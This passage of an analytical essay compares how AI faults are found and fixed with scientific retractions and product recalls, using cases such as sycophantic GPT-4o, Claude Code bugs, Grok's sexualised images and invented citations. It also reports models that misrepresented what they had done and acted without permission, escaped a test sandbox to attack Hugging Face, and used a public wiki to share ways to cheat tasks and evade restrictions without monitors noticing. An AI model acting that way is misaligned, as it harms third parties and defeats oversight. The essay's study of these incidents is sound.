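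Only the expert testers sensed a problem, and OpenAI overruled them, which it later called the wrong decision. Their warning was vague. Some were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. A company that cancelled every update that made somebody uneasy might release very few, but OpenAI could have delayed this one for a few days while the testers worked out what was bothering them.

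In 2026, OpenAI held back a model over safety concerns. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra that October. The model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Testing can evidently catch a fault in behaviour when the company measures it and is willing to act on the result.

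#### Noisy evaluations

Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, meaning tests whose scores vary by chance from one run to the next. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly. The standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 1.3 \text{ percentage points}$$

If 0.8% of requests go wrong and all of them get wrong answers, the expected test score falls by 0.64 points, which is half the standard error and too small a change to notice. At 16%, the score would fall by almost 13 points, which would be obvious. The real loss would have been smaller, because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and a test can only detect a server fault if it runs on the affected servers.

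The choice of tests matters as well as their size. Anthropic tried out the word limit in Claude Code for several weeks, and its evaluations showed no decline. When it later ran a broader set, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, as saying that his team had measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. The two figures can't be compared directly, because Anthropic's covers one change on one test, while Kennedy's combines defects, security problems and unfinished tasks. It's therefore hard to say how serious the faults were, even now that their dates are known.

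#### Differences between testing and real use

The bug that made Claude Code forgetful passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so short tests could not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce inside the company, one of them by hiding the bug in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

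Afterwards, engineers gave the faulty code to two of their own models to review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and the older Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered one bug that the engineers already knew about, so it gives little evidence of how many false alarms the newer model would raise in everyday use.

The word-selection fault of 2025 was even harder to diagnose. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. In December 2024, engineers had found that the system sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and had added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote that part of the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, which then started to affect users.

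#### Privacy and overlapping faults

Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't sent in as feedback. This protects people who may have told the model something private, but engineers often can't look at the answers that went wrong. Journal editors have a similar difficulty when they can't see a paper's raw data, though the AI company holds the evidence and has good reasons not to look at it freely. Protecting privacy justifies some delay in fixing faults, but less for advice that endangers someone than for a stray Thai character.

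In 2025, three overlapping faults made complaints harder to interpret because each affected different models and services at different rates. The misrouting was concentrated on certain people, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests usually went there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, and some had a long run of them while others saw nothing unusual. Anthropic noticed that complaints jumped on 29 August but didn't connect the jump with that day's change to its traffic, which seemed routine.

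Overlapping faults also made the repairs hard to notice in 2026. At least one of the three Claude Code faults was active on about 41 of the 47 days between 4 March and 20 April. A user who had complained about the reduced reasoning might have seen little improvement after Anthropic restored it on 7 April, because the bug that erased reasoning lasted three more days and the word limit took effect the following week.

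#### Complaints from users

Some users of a popular product always think it has got worse, so a company can't treat every complaint as evidence of a fault. Anthropic began looking into reports about Claude Code in early March and found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Many users thought the company was dismissing them. According to Nolan, the company's early statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and executives later described some of the changes as improvements made in response to feedback. Anthropic gave its full explanation on 23 April, three days after the last fix. It rejected the charge that it hadn't been open about the problems.

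The most useful complaints were specific. Anthropic says it was ultimately able to find and fix the faults because people used the tool's feedback command or posted examples that others could reproduce. An engineer can check such a complaint directly, much as an editor can check a duplicated image reported on PubPeer.

### Agents that attacked or misused websites

By 2026, companies were running AI agents, models that use software and websites to carry out tasks by themselves. When an agent does something harmful on somebody else's website, its developer may be the last to realize that the model caused the damage.

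On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, explains that OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit vulnerable software, and that they broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it knew the source. The models were under internal testing, so this was not a fault in a released product.

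Understanding what had gone wrong took longer than identifying the attacker. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the attack mainly as a security problem and only later concluded that the models had resorted to unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks. The security problem calls for better barriers around the test, and the later conclusion means that the models' behaviour needs correcting as well.

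Another case stayed out of public view for much longer. From May 2026, OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, using it as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks and get round the company's restrictions. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) describes how, in late August, two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found two months of this activity by searching the open web. Reuters published their findings on 4 September. By the next day, OpenAI had confirmed the incident and promised that within weeks it would have a framework for disclosing such events (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

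OpenAI had already known about the edits for some weeks, so the public date of discovery is later than the real one. The same could be true of any case that a company keeps private until a journalist asks about it. Stan reports that no automated monitoring caught the edits, but it is unclear how OpenAI found out. The private discovery did little to help the people who ran and used the wiki, because nobody had told the public what was editing the site.

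### Microsoft's internal records

A handful of well-described cases can't show how faults usually come to light. The best large dataset is Microsoft's records of incidents in services such as Azure OpenAI, through which customers use OpenAI's models. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of thousands of these incidents, from June 2020 to February 2024, with incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services.

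| Measure | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents detected by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents detected by automatic monitors | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Average time to mitigate, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Customers and engineers detected almost three times as large a share of incidents in the AI services as in other services, and incidents in the AI services took 72% longer to bring under control. The times are reported in units of undisclosed length because Microsoft's policy was to hide the actual times.

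Part of the reason is that the services were new. About 46% of them were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of software. The monitors were also less varied, with about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents they reported, compared with 74 elsewhere. Monitoring has probably improved since February 2024, when the data end.

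A more lasting difficulty is that monitors don't count a bad answer as a failure. Among the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues examined in detail, 14.5% involved invalid output, such as poor answers or a content filter that let harmful text through. Users reported many of these incidents. One monitor in the study raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. It would have raised no alarm about Anthropic's misrouted requests for their first 24 days, even if it had counted every one as a failure. A lower threshold would catch smaller faults but raise more false alarms, which already waste engineers' time.

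Incidents that monitors detected were fixed faster than those that people reported. A monitor's report often names the failing service and links to a repair guide, so it usually goes straight to the right team. But monitors may also catch simpler faults, so the difference doesn't prove that automatic detection saves time. People reported a larger share of Microsoft's AI incidents than of its other incidents, but that can't fully explain why the AI incidents took longer to fix, because they took longer whether a monitor or a person reported them.

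Engineers ended only 15.2% of the serious AI incidents with a rollback. They improvised a fix for 22.4%, and 19.7% cleared up by themselves. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6% of incidents by changing code. Writing and deploying new code takes time, and a quicker measure can stop the immediate harm. A workaround may leave the fault in the system, as one did for eight months with Anthropic's word-selection bug.

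The averages exclude incidents that were still open when the researchers collected their data, which makes the typical delay look shorter than it was. This effect is probably smaller than it is for retractions, because cloud companies rarely leave serious incidents open for years, but low-priority AI incidents often stayed unresolved for long periods.

### Incidents in public databases

Organisations' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 AI incidents (5%) studied in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases brought the other 456 to light. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz selected these incidents, from 2020 to 2026, from all 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused or nearly caused harm. They left out deliberate misuse, misinformation,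 scams and copyright disputes.

Some form of recall, suspension or removal occurred in 57.5% of the incidents, mostly in response to outside pressure after the harm had happened. The researchers identified these cases by automatically searching the reports for words such as "recall" and "shutdown". This method could count a demand for a shutdown as an actual shutdown, and it could miss cases where a company quietly repaired its system. The percentage also does not measure speed, so a product withdrawn after two years counts the same as one withdrawn overnight.

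Mumtaz and colleagues found at least partial compliance with the European Union's requirement to monitor high-risk systems after release in 87.5% of cases where an organisation had detected the incident itself, compared with 5.3% of cases where outsiders had detected it. But the researchers counted how an incident was detected as part of the evidence of monitoring, so a large gap was almost guaranteed. They also warn that there were only 24 internal cases and that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in other ways.

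#### Faults that never become public

The 5% figure is a poor measure of how often companies find their own faults. The database includes only incidents that become public, so it may miss faults that staff find and fix quietly. Suppose a group of companies has 1,000 faults. Staff are the first to find 800 of them, and eight of those become public. Outsiders are the first to find the other 200, and 152 of those become public. The database then holds 160 incidents, and staff found only eight (5%) of them, even though they found 80% of all the faults.

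In general, the odds that an incident in the database was found internally are

$$\frac{p_{\text{recorded}}}{1-p_{\text{recorded}}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{r_{\text{in}}}{r_{\text{out}}}$$

where p is the true share found internally, and r_in and r_out are the chances that a fault found inside or outside the company becomes public. In the example, this is 4 × (0.01 ÷ 0.76), or about 1 to 19. Nobody knows the two values of r for real companies, so the true share can't be calculated from the recorded one. Microsoft's records suggest that the distortion is large. Monitors alone detected 62% of its AI incidents, though many of those were outages, which the public database would seldom include.

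Later reporting gives some idea of how much companies haven't disclosed. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI revealed six more safety incidents and introduced a new process for staff to report them (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Ten days later, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had behaved in ways that outside evaluators would consider a problem. Many were not yet public. That is far more than the number of records in the AI Incident Database, but the two counts measure different things. Some of the episodes came from tests designed to make models misbehave, and most were not known to have harmed anyone.

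Companies' own accounts are selective too. Anthropic says it doesn't usually publish as much technical detail as it did in 2025 and 2026, after many customers had complained. If a company mainly explains faults that its tests missed and its users noticed, its accounts will make testing look worse than it is. They can show how testing fails, but not how often. Even when a smaller fault enters a public record, the dates may be missing. The summary in the OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026) reports that xAI acknowledged and fixed a bug that produced nonsense, but doesn't give the bug's start or end date.

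The missing cases bias the known delays in both directions. Faults that a company fixed within an hour are mostly absent, which makes correction look slower than it is. Faults that nobody has noticed are also absent, which makes it look faster. The first problem would be solved by an internal log of when each fault began, including faults that customers never saw. Only further searching can reduce the second, as when two researchers searched the open web and found a wiki full of messages between AI agents.

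## What a fix cannot reach

A provider that repairs a hosted model changes the answers people get from then on. Earlier answers stay in chat histories, social media posts, papers and court files. OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o in about a day, but that did not help anyone who had already followed the sycophantic version's advice.

Counting faulty answers is an adequate measure of exposure when one person asks a question and forgets the answer. It underestimates exposure when the model produces a picture or an invented reference, because other people can keep using these long after the provider has fixed the model.

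### Grok's sexualised images

In the last days of 2025, people began using Grok to make huge numbers of sexualised pictures, many from photographs of real women and children. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives the main dates, largely from the companies' own accounts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
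| 23–24 December 2025 | xAI adds a button to X that lets users edit any picture on the site with Grok |
| 28 December | X and xAI become aware of the sexualised images and start their crisis procedure |
| 8 January 2026 | xAI blocks requests for sexualised pictures of identifiable people on @Grok, its public account on X, and limits image generation there to paying users |
| 14 January | xAI extends the block to Grok's other versions, for all users |

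The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*, estimates that the chatbot produced about 3 million sexualised images on X in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 of people who appeared to be children. The Center, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced on X in that period. An AI tool classified 12,995 of the sample (65%) as sexualised, and the sample included 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children.

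The count begins the day after the companies became aware of the problem, so all 3 million images date from the decision stage. At the average rate of about 273,000 a day, acting a week sooner would have prevented roughly 1.9 million of them.

Chance adds little uncertainty to the total in a sample this large, but the figure for children could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes by the AI tool matter more for the total. The Center gives it an F1 score of 95%. This score combines precision (p), the share of flagged images that really are sexualised, with recall (r), the share of sexualised images that the tool flags:

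$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}, \qquad \text{true number} = \text{number flagged} \times \frac{p}{r}$$

If the tool's precision and recall are equal, its false alarms and misses cancel out and 3 million is right. If the tool raised no false alarms, an F1 of 95% means it missed almost a tenth of the sexualised images, and the true number is about 3.3 million. If it missed none, the true number is about 2.7 million. These figures depend on the tool having worked as well on the sample as it did when the Center measured its accuracy.

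The total also depends on the definition of "sexualised". The Center counted people in swimwear and didn't examine the prompts or the original photographs, so it couldn't tell which pictures were made without the person's consent. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted only images of women and estimated at least 1.8 million in nine days. They also used AI classifiers and checked a selection by hand. Neither figure is a count of victims, but the two estimates make it hard to doubt that there were well over a million such images.

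#### After the restrictions

The restrictions did change what Grok produced on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that around half of the images in a sample from late December showed people in minimal clothing, compared with less than 10% on 13 and 14 January. The total number of images had also fallen, so the number of sexualised pictures fell more steeply than their share.

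What happened elsewhere is less clear. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that the 14 January block covered Grok's separate app and website, but Conger and colleagues reported eight days later that both still let people generate sexual content. AI Forensics found that the app and website could produce much more explicit pictures than Grok did on X. X later said its measures had cut violations by about half. The Commissioner objected that nobody could tell what total had been halved, and that xAI had offered no figures for the app and website.

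None of these restrictions removed the old pictures. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The same share of the Center's estimated 23,000 such images would be about 6,800, though this figure is based on some 29 pictures and could easily be off by a third. Even when X removed a post, the picture still opened at its direct web address.

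X told the Commissioner that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, and that it had also searched for such posts itself. People can report only pictures they see, and pictures made in Grok's app are visible to others only if the user shares a link. The person shown in a picture may never learn that it exists. xAI said it had no reliable way to count the harmful images made in the app.

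Users could also download the pictures and post them anywhere. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, describes a lawsuit in which three teenagers in Tennessee allege that abusers used Grok to turn one plaintiff's school photographs into illegal sexual images, which then spread online.

Websites can block some copies by comparing each upload with a list of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known abuse images. xAI says it uses such lists. But the check can only catch pictures already on the list, and it doesn't always catch those. *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports a *New York Times* test that found X users still sharing abuse material that authorities had already flagged. That material may not have come from Grok, but a platform that misses known images will probably miss many new ones.

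### Withdrawn datasets and models

Researchers sometimes withdraw a dataset because it invades people's privacy or contains offensive labels. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) reports that two withdrawn datasets, DukeMTMC (video of people on a university campus) and MS-Celeb-1M (photographs of faces), remained widely available through file-sharing sites and in datasets derived from them. Published papers used them hundreds of times in the months after their withdrawal.

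*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) seems to point the other way. It searched GitHub for the names of seven withdrawn datasets and found no machine-learning system that used any of them. It also cites an earlier count of 21 GitHub projects that still used MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal. A search by name misses private projects and derived datasets with new names, so finding nothing is weak evidence that people had stopped using the originals. The newest of these counts is from 2023, so they don't show how common it is to use withdrawn datasets now.

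Some users may not know that a dataset has been withdrawn. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) found no standard process for withdrawing one. Creators often take a dataset down without saying why or telling people to stop using it. A journal that retracts a paper leaves a notice for later readers, but people who find a dataset's download page missing can't tell whether the dataset was withdrawn or the hosting lapsed.

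Corrections are also hard to keep track of. Researchers used the Iris dataset, a standard test for classification programs, for years before anyone discovered that several versions with different measurements were in circulation. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* suggests that sites hosting datasets document each revision and name someone to contact. A site that requires an account could also email everyone who downloaded the faulty version, but it couldn't reach people who got their copy from a colleague.

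Withdrawing a dataset also does not change the models already trained on it. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* found thousands of retracted papers in peS2o, and releasing a cleaned edition would not change the models already trained on the old one.

Open-weight models spread in much the same way, often faster. At gpt-oss-120b's rate of three million downloads a month, a fault that took six months to find would be in some 18 million downloads, though many of these would be repeats by the same users or by automated systems. People also retrain open models and release them under new names, so someone using a retrained version may not know that a warning about the original applies to it.

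### Invented references in papers and court filings

Language models sometimes invent references with plausible authors and titles. Researchers who don't check these references can put them into papers that libraries will keep for decades.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues used AI to check nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026 for fabricated references. They found such references in 2,810 papers, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The rate rose from one paper in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit, puts the number of fabricated references at 4,046.

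Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of these papers remained in the literature without correction, which means publishers had acted on about 45. That is far below the fifth to a third of papers that typically get a notice after public criticism. But many of these papers were only months old when the team checked in February 2026, and most may not have drawn a complaint, so the 98.4% figure is weak evidence of how journals respond once they know of a problem.

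The audit's count could be too high or too low. It classified about one reference in 24,000 as invented, so wrongly flagging just one real reference in every 100,000 would account for 971 of the supposedly invented references, almost a quarter of the total. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane noted that the team had validated its method on 500 records but had published too few details for others to judge it.

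*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports 125.6 million references in the papers, of which the team checked the 97.1 million that had a DOI or PubMed number. An invented reference is less likely to have a working identifier, so the 28.5 million unchecked references may well contain a higher share of fakes.

Smaller studies in computing have found the same increase. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent event. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, found that invented references at one conference rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The study began with 464 suspicious references across all its venues, and a manual check using a deliberately strict standard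 confirmed only 30. A journal that sent out correction notices based on an automatic search alone would therefore risk wrongly accusing many authors.

#### What journals should do about them

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue that a paper with an invented reference should be retracted, because its authors are responsible for everything in it. Topaz would retract a paper only if the invented references are central to its conclusions, as they might be in one paper where 18 of the 30 references appeared to be fake. About 91% of the papers in the audit had only one or two such references.

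Topaz's position seems more sensible for a stray invented reference in an introduction, although Bauchner and Rivara have a point that it shows nobody checked that part of the text. A journal could publish a short correction as soon as it confirms that a reference doesn't exist, and take longer to decide whether the rest of the paper is sound.

Delaying corrections lets the errors spread. Topaz says other papers have already begun citing some of the invented works, according to HealthDay. Each new citation makes the work look more real to the next author, who may copy it without looking it up. Review articles are a particular worry because the audit found a 57% higher rate of invented references in them than in other papers. Better models may invent fewer references, but someone still has to find and correct the ones already in print.

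In court, an opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to look up each case cited in a brief, whereas most papers have no opponent. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions and told the judge, who fined the lawyers responsible $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every real judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

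### Advice that people have already followed

Most faulty chatbot answers are never published. Someone asks about a medicine or a contract and acts on the answer. If the provider later discovers that the answer was wrong, it can correct the model without that person hearing about it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published general explanations of some of their faults, but a user would have to find one and work out whether it applied to a conversation from weeks earlier.

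A provider could warn some of these people directly, because it often stores the conversations of users with accounts. If a journal retracted a paper, software could search stored answers for the paper's DOI or title and add a warning to each conversation that relied on it. If certain servers were faulty, the provider might be able to tell from its logs which requests they had handled. Sycophantic answers would be harder to find, because someone would have to judge each conversation. The provider could still send a general warning to everyone who used the faulty version.

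The value of a warning depends on how quickly people act. Suppose that people act on an answer at a constant rate, and that half of them have done so after h days. The share who have not yet acted when a warning arrives on day t is

$$2^{-t/h}$$

A warning on day five arrives in time for only 3% of people if h is one day, but for 89% if h is 30 days. Warnings would therefore help most with slow decisions, such as whether to have an operation or how to argue a court case. Some people who have already acted could still limit the damage by stopping a medicine or amending a document.

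Searching private conversations for faulty answers raises a privacy concern, even if software does it and no employee reads them. A warning could also reveal a sensitive question to someone else who uses the same phone. Many people use a model through another company's app, so the model's provider knows only that company and would have to ask it to pass on the warning.

It is also uncertain how many people would respond. RetractoBot's emails had no measurable effect, but a warning could work better if it reaches people before they decide whether to follow the advice. A provider could test this by warning a random half of the affected users immediately and the rest a few days later, then asking both groups what they had done. Delaying the second group's warning would be wrong if the advice was dangerous.

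| What remains | Who could still correct it | What nobody can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in stored conversations | The provider, by warning the user | Advice the user has passed on by word of mouth |
| Pictures on a social network | The network, by deleting both the post and the file | Private downloads and screenshots |
| Downloaded datasets and models | The hosting site, by writing to registered users | Copies held by people it can't identify |
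| Invented references in papers | The journal, with a correction | Copies of the paper that readers saved and never check again |
| Decisions based on a wrong answer | The person who made them, if they are reversible | Harm that is already permanent |

Warning users would not be enough in the Grok case, because most of the people harmed had not typed the prompts. When someone used the editing button on a picture on X, X could in principle have notified the account that posted it. But if a stranger had uploaded the photograph, the person in it might have no account, and X would have no way of knowing whom to tell.

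## What the scientific record predicts for AI

Journals typically take about two years to retract a faulty paper. Companies began fixing each of the eight AI faults that have published dates within five weeks, so the two-year figure doesn't apply to hosted models. The causes of delay, which differ from one stage to the next, may apply better.

### Comparing the stages

In both science and AI, outsiders find most of the faults that become public, though the public record of AI incidents leaves out those that companies fix quietly. Anyone can look at the figure a critic is complaining about in a published paper, but a chatbot's reply usually goes to one person, who asked because they didn't know the answer, and the next person to ask may get a different reply. The volunteers who find so many duplicated images in papers would have no comparable collection of chatbot replies to search. They can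 question the model themselves, which works for faults that ordinary prompts trigger, but much less well for a fault that appears only after weeks of conversation with someone in distress.

AI providers have usage logs, and journals have nothing comparable. Software could search millions of conversations for a pattern that no single user would notice, if the provider's privacy rules allow it and somebody knows what to look for. Detection should therefore be fast for faults in public output, such as Grok's pictures, and could be very slow for bad advice given in private conversations.

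The decision stage has the most in common with publishing, because the producer still judges its own error. OpenAI overruled testers who were uneasy about GPT-4o, much as journals have delayed acting on complaints about their own papers. But a rollback is an easier decision than a retraction, because it involves no accusation of fraud and the company can reverse it the following week if it proves unnecessary. A provider can also act before it understands the cause. The slow decisions are likely to involve faults that users enjoy or that save the company money.

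Science and AI differ most in how corrections spread, because a provider can change every new reply from a hosted model. But saved outputs and downloaded models are as hard to correct as old PDFs of papers.

### Records from other industries

Besides scientific papers, AI has precedents in drugs, medical devices and cars, whose makers also correct products after release. Each industry's faults resemble a different kind of AI fault.

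#### Drugs

Some harms show up only in statistics. When a patient has a heart attack while taking a painkiller, neither the patient nor the doctor can tell whether the drug caused it. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) reviewed withdrawals between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal in any country was six years, and only about a tenth of the products were withdrawn worldwide. Many of the early reports described single cases and proved little at the time, so not all of the delay was avoidable. A chatbot that slightly worsened the judgement of a few vulnerable users would cause this kind of harm. Each case would have other possible explanations, so the company would need a comparison group to detect the effect.

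#### AI medical devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked the recall records of all 950 AI devices the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. Sixty devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls, including 109 for diagnostic or measurement errors. Of the 182 recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, and 59.3% were still unresolved in November 2024, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

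The 43.4% has the same weakness as average times to retraction, because a recently cleared device can only have had an early recall. It also counts a device once for each recall. The survival curve in the same study is a better guide. It shows that 96.6% of devices had no recall after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. The risk of a first recall was therefore about 3.4% in the first year, 1.6% a year over the next two and 0.9% a year over the two after that. Recalls really were concentrated early, but the risk may have fallen either because makers had removed the worst faults or because people had stopped looking.

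AI-enabled medical devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar association in 903 devices. Lee and colleagues left out software updates not labelled as recalls, so their data probably miss many of the fastest fixes.

These devices are the closest precedent for a model built into another company's product. The model's developer, the product's maker and the hospital each control part of the repair, and any of them can delay it.

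#### Ordinary cars

US carmakers must write to owners within 60 days of reporting a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and the repair is free. Even so, NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) found that 62.1% of vehicles had been repaired by the fifth quarterly report, for recalls that major manufacturers issued between 2018 and 2022. This figure excludes vehicles reported as scrapped, stolen or exported. The age of the cars and any wait for the repair affected the rate.

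Car recalls are the best available guide to corrections of open-weight models, whose users also have to install the repair themselves. They are probably an optimistic guide, because a carmaker can look up an owner's address, while the developer of an open model may know only the number of downloads.

#### Waymo's robotaxis

Waymo owns its driverless cars and updates their software itself, much as a provider controls a hosted model. In mid-September 2025 it finished a broad rollout of software that made some cars stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The first known case was on 22 September, according to the company's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Engineers identified the behaviour in October, a safety committee approved an urgent update on 30 October, and all 3,067 cars had it by 17 November, 56 days after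 the first known case. Waymo didn't decide to call this a recall until 2 December. A journal, by contrast, normally finishes its investigation before it warns readers.

Updating every car didn't end the problem. The Austin school district told NHTSA that five incidents happened after Waymo announced its changes (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Accident investigators at the NTSB are examining others from January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the known incidents had happened after it (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

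That pattern alone doesn't prove that the fix did little, because the fault had two months to cause incidents before the update and almost a year afterwards. Even if the update had cut the rate by three-quarters, more than half of the incidents would still have come after it. But reach overstates success when the correction is incomplete. If every car has an update that prevents 75% of violations, reach is 100% but effective reach is 75%.

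Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026 and near San Francisco in May. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company restricted freeway driving both times while it worked on the problem, and had updated all 3,871 cars by 29 June, 79 days after the first event. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents involving Waymo's cars in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country.

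Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. One was for cars that failed to respond properly to police directing traffic, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had completed the update for this problem on 6 November. The other recall, for closed lanes, still had no fix on 30 November.

Keeping the cars off freeways prevents the fault from causing harm even before anyone knows how to repair it. In April, Waymo had also kept its cars off roads at risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A journal's closest equivalent is an expression of concern, which leaves the paper in circulation. An AI provider can switch off a feature, as xAI eventually did when it blocked some image requests to Grok.

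Chatbot errors will probably take longer to detect than Waymo's, because when a car passes a school bus, the bus driver, the children and often a police officer are there to see it.

| Precedent | Lag | Reach | Similar AI fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug withdrawals | Median of 6 years from first reported reaction to first withdrawal | About 10% of products withdrawn worldwide | Harm that only statistics reveal |
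| AI medical devices | 43% of recalls within a year of clearance | 41% of recalls resolved | A model inside another company's product |
| Ordinary car recalls | Letter to owners within 60 days of the defect report | 62% repaired by the fifth quarterly report | A downloaded open-weight model |
| Waymo's completed software updates | 56 and 79 days from first known event to last car updated | Every car, but similar incidents followed | A hosted model |

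Papers remain the best precedent for outputs that people save and pass on, such as invented references.

### What volume does to exposure

Suppose a model gives 100 million replies a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. Users would then receive 10,000 harmful replies a day. The table shows the total they would receive if the developer released a fix after 3, 30 or 1,000 days.

The "no copies" column assumes a hosted model whose replies nobody uses again. The "saved outputs" column assumes that 1% of harmful replies are saved as pictures, posts or references, and that other people use each of these 100 times. The "old model copies" column assumes an open-weight model with a tenth of all use staying on unrepaired copies, and its count stops at day 1,000.

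| Days until the fix | No copies | Saved outputs | Old model copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 1,027,000 |
| 30 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 1,270,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 20 million | 10 million |

Fixing the hosted model on day 3 instead of day 30 prevents 90% of the exposure, even when outputs persist, because the model produces fewer faulty ones. For the open-weight model, the earlier fix prevents only 19%. The developer of an open-weight model would reduce exposure far more by persuading people to update than by finishing the repair a few weeks earlier.

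A thousand days is close to the mean time journals take to retract a paper. In that time, a paper cited ten times a year would collect about 27 citations, while the chatbot in this example would give 10 million harmful replies. A citation and a harmful reply aren't equivalent, but a delay that does modest damage in publishing could be disastrous in a popular chatbot. Companies usually replace a hosted model long before 1,000 days have passed, which may remove a fault even if nobody noticed it. But if the training method caused the fault and is used again, the next model may have it too.

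### The dispute over gradual deployment

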